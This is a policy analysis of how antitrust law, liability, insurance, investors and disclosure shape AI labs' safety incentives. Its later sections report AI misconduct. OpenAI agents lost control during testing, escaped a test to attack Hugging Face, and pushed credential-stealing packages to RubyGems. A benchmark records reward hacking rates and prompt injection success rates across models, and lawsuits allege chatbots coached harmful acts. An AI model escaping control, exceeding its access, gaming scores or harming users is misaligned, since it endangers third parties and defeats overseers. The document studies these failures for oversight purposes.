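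The payoff table shows why this suspicion is reasonable. Each lab earns 6 if both wait and 3 if neither does. Two firms deciding whether to fix high prices could face the same payoffs, and competition law exists partly to stop them from reaching the more profitable outcome. Customers lose from a price agreement, but people outside the labs may gain from three more months of testing, so a regulator can't tell the two kinds of agreement apart from profits alone.

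The critics have a stronger case against some parts of Amodei's plan than others. Outside evaluators at Anthropic don't prevent anyone from entering the market. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would spare most start-ups, at least until they caught up, and if it slowed only the leaders, it would help those behind them. But private standards that the leading labs wrote together could easily favor their own methods. Gomez also has an interest in the outcome, because Cohere sells competing models and would not want these labs to set its rules.

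The labs' motives don't show that their account of competition is false. A lab can gain from a rule that also makes people safer, as both firms do in Laufer and colleagues' model when a strong rule binds them. A regulator could respond to the cartel objection by writing the standards itself and publishing criteria that any evaluator can meet. Leaving the labs to compete without rules would also answer the objection, but it would not address the danger the labs describe.

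### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without hearing any justification. An agreement to limit output is usually one of these, and a court could easily see a joint pause as limiting the output of new AI models.

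A safety defense might fail even under the rule of reason. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which rests on the assumption that competition produces better results. That assumption is close to the market prediction, so labs that want to slow down together have to persuade a judge that AI is an exception.

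Felstead explains that the legal risk depends on how a pause works. If each lab decides for itself to stop when its model fails a safety test, there is no agreement and little risk. If each lab instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them when to stop, the arrangement is riskier but defensible. A formal agreement among the labs carries the most legal risk. The features that would make it work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists.

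On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they rely almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and other executives' replies as acceptance. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

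Amodei had foreseen an antitrust problem, writing that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time.

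Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate talks about safety from agreements on speed. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and needed no waiver to talk. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, also thinks existing law allows genuine cooperation on safety. The government's 2014 statement on cybersecurity supports their view, since it lets companies share technical information about threats in most cases. However, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The second step of Amodei's plan includes limits on pace, so a waiver that covered only conversations would not be enough.

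Official guidance could reduce the uncertainty, but in December 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. It began asking for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The White House accord of September 29 doesn't resolve the uncertainty. Its six signers agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal encouragement from officials does not excuse an illegal agreement.

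Felstead prefers a statute that requires every frontier lab to stop when a model crosses a defined danger threshold. Labs that obey such a law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Each lab would also know that its rivals had to stop. If a government leaves safety to the market and enforces antitrust law strictly, a lab that wants to wait may have to do so alone.

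## Whether lawsuits, insurers and investors make labs pay for harm

A lab that delays release to test may lose sales to rivals that don't. In the earlier example of two labs choosing between testing and early release, the prospect of paying damages led both to test. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has something similar in mind when he calls liability the best way to guarantee safety. Damages can also cover harm that customers ignore, because people can sue a lab without having bought anything from it. But a lab will change its plans only if it expects to pay for much of the harm it causes.

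### The gap that liability has to close

Suppose a lab would gain $300 million by skipping a round of tests. If an accident happens, the lab loses $2 billion in business and repairs, and other people lose $20 billion. Let p be the amount by which skipping the tests raises the chance of an accident. Without liability, skipping pays the lab when

p × $2 billion < $300 million

which is true whenever p is below 15%. But an accident costs everyone together $22 billion, so skipping does more harm than good once p is above about 1.4%. If p is 5%, the lab expects to come out $200 million ahead, while other people expect to lose $1 billion.

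The 1.4% figure is based on counting the whole $300 million as a gain to society. If the lab would take much of that money from rivals by releasing first, the acceptable risk is even lower.

If the lab had to compensate everyone, an accident would cost it the full $22 billion, and it would skip the tests only when p was below 1.4%. The regulator wouldn't need to know p or the cost of the tests, since the lab would weigh them itself.

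Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more than officials about the risks and the cost of reducing them. It also costs less to run, because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to check careful companies too. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for all the harm they might do, or when they would often escape a lawsuit because the harm is thinly spread, slow to appear or hard to trace.

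Labs know far more about their models than officials do, which favors liability over regulation. Labs can also usually pay for the harm caused by everyday errors. The case for regulation is strongest for disasters, which could cost more than a lab owns.

### How the gap reopens

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes companies that can't pay for all the harm they cause. Such a company treats any loss greater than its assets as equal to its assets, so it takes too little care. If the lab in the example is worth $10 billion, it can't lose more than that, so skipping the tests is profitable when p is below 3%.

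Suppose the lab can pay in full, but the victims have a 50% chance of proving that its model caused the accident. The lab's expected payment is then $10 billion instead of $20 billion. If there is also a 40% chance that a court will hold the lab legally responsible, the expected payment falls to $4 billion.

| Situation | Lab's expected loss from an accident | Skipping pays when p is below |
|---|---|---|
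| No liability | $2 billion | 15% |
| Full liability | $22 billion | 1.4% |
| Lab is worth only $10 billion | $10 billion | 3% |
| Victims can prove causation half the time | $12 billion | 2.5% |
| Same, with a 40% chance that the law makes the lab pay | $6 billion | 5% |
| All three problems | $3.6 billion | 8.3% |

The 40% is an invented figure for a real legal uncertainty. In most American accident law, liability depends on whether the defendant was negligent. Under a formula from Judge Learned Hand, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. At a p of 2%, the lab's tests would cost $300 million and prevent an expected $440 million of harm, so skipping them would be negligent. In practice, though, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry. If every lab skips the same tests, a jury may decide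 that skipping them was normal and therefore not negligent.

Courts also refuse to award compensation for some losses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover purely financial losses through negligence claims. A lab whose model shut down a city's payment system might owe nothing to many of the shops that lost a day's sales.

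### When a lab underestimates the danger

Full liability also fails if a lab thinks its model is safer than it is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, analyze a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society. In the first of two periods, the developer can release its model to everyone or to a limited group of testers. The test may reveal how much harm the model does. In the second period, the developer either releases the model widely or withdraws it.

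Suppose the model is worth $100 to each user, and society expects each user to cause $150 of harm to other people. The model should stay off the market. But if the developer expects only $60 of harm per user, it expects to pay $60 in damages for each $100 sale, so it releases the model. The developer pays damages only after the harm has occurred, which is too late to change its decision to release.

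A regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. In the second period, it could charge nothing for a beneficial model and take all the revenue from a harmful one. But in the first period, it has to induce the developer to test on the right number of people, and the right charge depends on what the developer privately believes. If the regulator relied on the developer's stated beliefs to set the charge, the developer would exaggerate its worries to pay less.

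Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage approval process solves the problem:

1. The regulator approves an immediate release or limits the developer to a test with a set number of people.
2. After seeing the results, the regulator allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

The right size for the test depends on how much it is likely to teach. In the model, the chance of learning the truth from m testers is (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number needed to be certain, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a larger test helps. When the risk is high enough to require a test, the best size is

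m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

up to a maximum of κ. N is the population, and Λ is the expected benefit per person of a later release, divided by the expected net harm of adding one tester. With a population of 1 million, a κ of 10,000, an α of 0.5 and a Λ of 0.01, the regulator would allow 2,500 testers, who would have a 50% chance of revealing the truth. An optimistic developer might put Λ at 0.02 and want all 10,000.

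Two-stage approval still gives the best result when a developer can't pay for all the harm, because it doesn't rely on payment. But this finding comes from a theoretical model with only one developer, so there is no race, and a regulator that makes no mistakes. Society's beliefs are also used to evaluate every outcome, so if the developer is right and the public is too worried, two-stage approval blocks a useful product. The regulator must also be able to stop the harm by withdrawing the AI model, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

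The argument for approval therefore depends partly on whether labs are too optimistic. Amodei's public warnings don't sound optimistic, but the lab willing to release a powerful model first is likely to be the one that most underestimates its risks, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit over the July attack on Hugging Face tests whether a lab has to pay when it harms strangers. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleged, the company had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

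Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices and by letting its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a large part of the community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he wants court orders, repayment of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The case is still at the allegation stage.

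The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counts once, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But a court could also count misleading statements. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one, because the company had made so many misleading communications about its pelvic mesh.

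The nuisance claim is harder to predict. California courts have used this theory to make paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected it in a 2021 opioid case. A ruling for California would matter to other labs because the state could win without adding up each victim's losses.

OpenAI says that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the other labs have the same problem, OpenAI may have a better defense against a negligence claim, but that would not make the public safer.

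The case also depends on an elected official choosing to bring it, so it is closer to Lina Khan's idea of enforcement than to the market prediction that developers will take care because they expect victims to sue.

### The chatbot injury cases

Users and their families have brought many more cases. Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) lists seven new product liability suits against OpenAI that month. Judge Stephen Murphy's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated a group of such cases in California so that one court can handle them together. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints from one week in October, eight from states and five from private plaintiffs.

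The private cases differ in how hard it is to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT gave her a day-by-day plan for stopping her medication and that she followed it until shortly before she died. If the chat logs match their account, the link is fairly direct. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the parents also argue OpenAI knew how to prevent the advice, because its published rules for its models set firmer limits on copyright than on medical advice. OpenAI had not answered in court when that article appeared.

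In other cases, the injury also depends on a person's own decision. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, say ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies this and blames his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of the product, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A jury could accept the family's account of the conversations and still disagree about what caused his death.

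OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If the court agrees that ChatGPT isn't a product, the plaintiffs can't use the law on defective products, which can make a company pay even if it was careful.

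Another federal judge in Florida took a different view in May 2025. She let a mother sue Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide and treated its app as a product for some of the claims. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026. The settlements spared the families the wait for a verdict but left open whether a chatbot app counts as a product in future cases.

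On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts, claiming that it advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. The states mostly avoid the question of whether a chatbot caused a particular death, because they don't have to prove that to show that a company deceived its customers. But a lab can reduce its exposure to such claims by promising less, which doesn't make its model any safer.

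Courts have recently ordered large payments in related cases. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for harm to children, and a judge later added more than $500 million and ordered changes to its products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026). But the total is less than a thousandth of Meta's market value, and Meta is appealing.

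Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for copying their books, and a judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025). This shows that a lab can survive a very large bill. However, copyright plaintiffs have two advantages that a victim of a cyberattack may lack. The law sets damages for each work, and a company's files can show what it copied.

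### How an insurer could make a lab test

If labs expect to pay damages, they have a reason to buy insurance, and their insurers then have a reason to care about safety. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay the $20 billion in the first example. If skipping the tests raises the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, the insurer's expected payout rises by $600 million. An insurer that can see whether the lab tested will charge $600 million more if the lab didn't. Skipping the tests saves the lab only $300 million, so it tests.

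But if the insurer can't see whether the lab tested, it has to charge the same price either way. The lab then risks only its own $2 billion, and skipping pays whenever p is below 15%, just as it does without liability. Economists call this effect moral hazard. An insurer can reduce it in several ways:

- Make the lab pay part of the damages. If the lab pays the first $3 billion, skipping pays only when p is below 6%.
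- Inspect the lab before setting the price, and again while the policy runs.
- Require particular precautions as a condition of cover, as some cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication.
- Exclude certain risks, or refuse to pay if the lab breaks the terms.

Insurance has an advantage over damages alone because the lab pays before any accident, at a price based on the insurer's estimate of the risk. It can therefore correct for a lab's optimism, much like the advance charge in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues. But an optimistic lab will think the insurance is overpriced and may not buy it. A lab that can't pay for all the harm it might cause also has less reason to buy insurance, because part of the premium would cover damages it would otherwise escape through bankruptcy.

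*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) is the most detailed study of whether this approach could work for frontier AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer, although he says it didn't fund the research.

His evidence from other kinds of insurance is mixed. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its prices based on what it finds. Insurance against rare, catastrophic pollution seems to reduce it, while insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes makes it worse. Some insurers do more to help customers avoid lawsuits than to help them avoid accidents. Cyber insurers, for example, have hired lawyers who keep damaging information hidden. Under a negligence standard, an insurer that covers a whole industry may prefer to keep that industry's safety standards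 low, because its customers then have a lower standard to meet.

### Whether labs can pay

Trout found little evidence that the major developers are judgment-proof in the ordinary sense of being unable to pay for a disaster, though he had expected this to be the main reason to insure them. He asked whether each could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, and many start-ups probably couldn't. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money if their investors didn't panic.

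His figures date from 2025, and both labs have grown much larger since. California's AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to the two labs, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. But a lab may already have committed the money it raised for chips by the time the victims of an accident sue.

The $20 billion figure also reflects what insurers can pay, not how much harm AI could do. Amodei has warned of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a disaster did $500 billion of damage to other people, a lab worth $100 billion could pay at most a fifth of it. Even a very rich lab can therefore be judgment-proof against the harms that most worry people.

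Trout thinks other problems matter more, mainly the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and safety research that benefits rivals who didn't pay for it. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of an accident. If that guess is right, damages may also change labs' behavior less than the arithmetic suggests.

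### What insurers cover now

Labs have ordinary business insurance, but far too little to cover a disaster. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. In the example, a 3% increase in risk would raise the expected cost of a $50 million policy by $1.5 million, too little to persuade a lab to give up $300 million. The head of Testudo, a company that insures AI risks, says the biggest labs would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

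Insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from a general liability policy. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, the insurer Berkley goes further with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI.

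These exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI. Those companies might ask labs to cover their losses or use AI less, and either would cost labs money. But an absolute exclusion applies no matter how carefully a lab tested its model, so it gives customers no reason to choose the safer lab. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and says it will advise clients to look for other insurers.

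Cyber insurers are moving in the other direction. The leading ones now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, according to *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine. But a policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, and some insurers exclude single failures that affect many customers at once. An executive at the broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 linked claims caused by one AI provider's error. A serious failure could produce linked claims like these, since thousands of companies may rely on the same lab's model.

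Trout doesn't expect insurers to solve this problem on their own. Based on conversations with them, he estimates that a few hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes would cost about 6% to 10% of the policy limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He thinks insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

He proposes that the government require the few most advanced developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes. A lab couldn't meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the subsidiary would have little reason to challenge the lab. He hopes the labs would form a mutual, a jointly owned insurer that could inspect its members and pay for shared safety research. If they didn't, the government could force insurance companies to create a joint pool.

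Critics doubt that insurers could tell a safe lab from a dangerous one. Trout concedes that this would be difficult but points out that a government agency would have the same trouble. Insurers have done fairly well at pricing rare risks they had thought about, such as nuclear accidents, and badly with ones they hadn't, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Trout's plan is a binding rule, though private companies would carry out most of it. Without such a rule, regulators can't assume that insurers will inspect labs for catastrophic risks. Some industry officials also want the government to cover the largest losses. That would weaken labs' incentive to avoid such losses unless they paid a realistic price for the coverage.

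### What investors can discipline

Investors can refuse a lab money, demand a lower price for its shares or push out its managers. But they care about harm to strangers mainly when it costs the company. In the first example, suppose skipping the tests raises the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points. An unregulated lab then gains $300 million from skipping them and expects to lose $100 million, so a well-informed investor who cared only about returns would favor skipping them. Under full liability, the lab would expect to lose $1.1 billion, and the same investor would object. Investors can therefore strengthen the pressure from customers and courts but can't easily replace it.

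Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they invested. A venture capital fund expects many of its companies to fail and relies on a few very large successes, which makes it more tolerant of risk than the public is. In March 2025, investors valued OpenAI at roughly 75 times its most recent annual revenue, by Trout's calculation. At that price, they were paying mostly for future growth, so a delay could worry them more than a small chance of disaster.

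Outsiders can't easily see how investors react to accidents at a private lab, because it has no daily share price. Economists usually measure such reactions with an event study, which compares a company's share price after an incident with the price expected from wider market movements. Companies such as Alphabet do have daily share prices, but these also reflect advertising, cloud computing and much else.

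Falls in share prices after AI errors are hard to interpret. In the best-known case, in February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a mistake about a space telescope in an advertisement. Investors may have cared about accuracy, but many feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft, and that fear would push a company to release products faster. Studies of share prices after product recalls and data breaches cover many more incidents, though mostly at companies with simpler products.

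Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to list their shares, which would give investors more information and power. A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe its material risks in a prospectus, and buyers can sue if it misstates or leaves out important facts. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. A lab that claimed to test every model thoroughly would therefore need evidence of that testing.

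A prospectus must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, so the law doesn't require it to cover all the harm that a model might do to other people. Companies also tend to list every conceivable danger without saying how likely each one is. Investors who read that AI might cause a catastrophe would learn little about whether a lab had skipped its safety tests. If the lab lied about the tests and its share price later fell, shareholders could sue for their losses, but any damages would go to them and not to the people the model had harmed.

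## What outsiders can see of a lab's incentives and conduct

Customers, courts, insurers and investors can punish a lab only for conduct they know about. A regulator that relies on them needs to know more, because it also has to judge whether their pressure is working. Observability is how much an outsider can see of the lab's incentives, its safety work, its release decisions and the harm that results.

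Without a lawsuit or a leak, the public would probably not learn whether the legal chatbot's product manager had a bonus that depended on the launch date, how many people checked the chatbot's answers about eviction, whether anyone objected to the release, or how many tenants missed their deadlines.

The table shows roughly who can see what. Its middle column applies to a regulator that can demand documents or to an embedded evaluator (an outside expert who works inside the lab with much the same access as an employee).

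| | The public | A regulator or embedded evaluator | Nobody outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Prices, funding rounds, formal control of the board | Partnership terms, bonus rules, revenue by customer | How much weight managers give to each |
| Safety work | Published test results, names of teams | Staff numbers, computing budgets, test logs | Whether staff felt free to look for bad news |
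| Release decisions | Launch dates, announced delays, rules for overrides | Objections, exceptions, actual overrides | Doubts that nobody wrote down |
| Outcomes | Lawsuits, disclosed incidents | Incident reports, near misses, internal logs | Harm that nobody has noticed |

### Incentives

Reporters usually find out how much money a lab has raised and at what valuation. As private companies, Anthropic and OpenAI have not had to publish accounts. If they list their shares as planned, they will have to disclose audited revenue, their top executives' pay and their largest shareholders.

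The formal structures of OpenAI and Anthropic are public. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of its board. Both companies present these arrangements as protection for their missions. Outsiders can't easily find out whether the foundation or the trust has ever delayed a release that managers wanted, which would be the best test of that protection.

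The terms of large partnerships are harder to see. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about the deals between them. A year later, its staff reported that the deals gave some investors a share of the lab's revenue and a right to be consulted. Some labs had also promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff did not publish the contracts. A regulator can therefore learn about such incentives if it asks, but a customer or an insurer usually can't.

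Even a regulator that had every contract and bonus plan would not know how managers weigh them. Two executives with the same number of shares may respond differently to the same failed test.

### Safety work and release decisions

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), researchers sent 35 questions to nine AI companies in April. Five replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Asked roughly how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research, Z.ai answered "10+", while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers.

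Computing power may matter more than the number of staff, because safety researchers need it to run experiments. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team that studied how to control very capable AI. Fortune reported in 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, that the team never got close to that amount, citing anonymous sources. While the team existed, OpenAI published nothing that would have let outsiders check whether it was keeping the promise.

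Labs publish more about their rules for releasing models than about how they apply those rules. OpenAI's published safety framework, for example, lets the company's leaders overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, but the public can't see how often they have done so. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body, if any, can stop a release at Google DeepMind without the executives' agreement.

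In the survey, OpenAI said that many of its own teams were using the model before outside testers had finished their safety tests. Google DeepMind said that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and had not mentioned them in its summary of the model. The changes may well have been harmless, but customers who relied on the published results could not have known that the tested model differed slightly from the released one.

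Outsiders can see a delay if the lab announces it, as Anthropic did in November. A lab has some reason to announce a delay, because it makes the lab look careful, but no such reason to announce a decision to proceed over a tester's objection. The public usually learns of those decisions from employees, and the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy.

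### What the indexes measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they might disclose. These include how a company divides computing power among its teams, which government contracts are its largest, and whether it reports misuse of its model. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

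The drop from 58 exaggerates how much companies changed, because the researchers kept only 9 of the previous 100 indicators as they were, made several others stricter, and scored a different set of companies. But disclosure did get worse in some cases. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

The results give the market prediction a little support. Companies that sell mainly to businesses took the top three places, as we would expect if business buyers ask more questions. But the largest labs ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these labs want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little incentive to reach the top. The researchers don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects that companies disclose least about. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, similarly attributes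 the differences between companies mainly to how much each one chooses to prioritize transparency, not to industry-wide incentives.

The AI Safety Index grades safety practices as well as disclosure. Seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 1, and three of them (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) failed.

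These grades are based mostly on what the companies chose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it had to assume official reports were truthful and often could not tell a company with poor safety practices from one that said little about them. It did not grade spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. The institute also campaigns for stricter rules, although independent reviewers set the grades.

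The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence collected about a month before its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI may still have tested its models better than its rivals did. For a regulator, the index is more reliable for comparing companies than for predicting accidents.

### Gray Swan's tests

Outsiders who test models directly don't have to rely on the labs' own accounts. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes the results of 17 benchmarks.

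One evaluation measures how often models reward hack, meaning they exploit a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the rates across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Google had the two best models at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers with up to 15 tries compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A company choosing an agent could use these figures, but the ranking changes with the test.

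Gray Swan also does private evaluations for labs, and it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. It says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps full editorial control. Nvidia's poor result on prompt injection offers some reassurance that the tests don't favor its models.

The tracker is probably the best example of evidence that customers could use without help from the law. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes it will start a "race to the top". The tracker is only days old, so nobody knows yet whether it will change what buyers choose. It also covers only models that Gray Swan can access, so it would not have warned anyone about an unreleased model inside a lab.

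### Incidents that labs have to report

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write that the public knows about this summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. A victim may notice a break-in on its own computers but may not be able to tell that another company's AI model was responsible.

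Two state laws are meant to make incident reporting less voluntary. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a general limit of 72 hours. Labs that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

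These deadlines help only if the incident counts. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group known as LawAI, points out how narrow California's four categories are:

- Theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury.
- Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
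- A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

An agent could therefore escape from a test and attack another company without the lab having to report it. When an incident counts, the lab must report only the date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. The public sees only an annual summary. Large labs must also send the state quarterly summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. A lab that does less assessment will have less to include. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend changes, including a new definition that would cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

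OpenAI did report that attack to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models, so the European rules seemed to work better. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that it was far from certain that the rules required the report.

The first problem is the definition of a serious incident. Legislators wrote it for AI systems, meaning products set up for particular uses, and later applied it to the underlying models without adapting it. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" appears to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI did not have to report the attack.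 The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding.

The second problem is that the act applies most clearly to models on the EU market. The main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The duty to report was clearer because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, also took part. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to tell the AI Office.

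In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI read the law narrowly or had some other motive.

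Neither law clearly covers near misses, in which a model almost causes serious harm. Near misses may be the only warning of a disaster that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy of notifying outside authorities when a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI has since said it is willing to share information about incidents voluntarily.

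### Evaluators inside the labs

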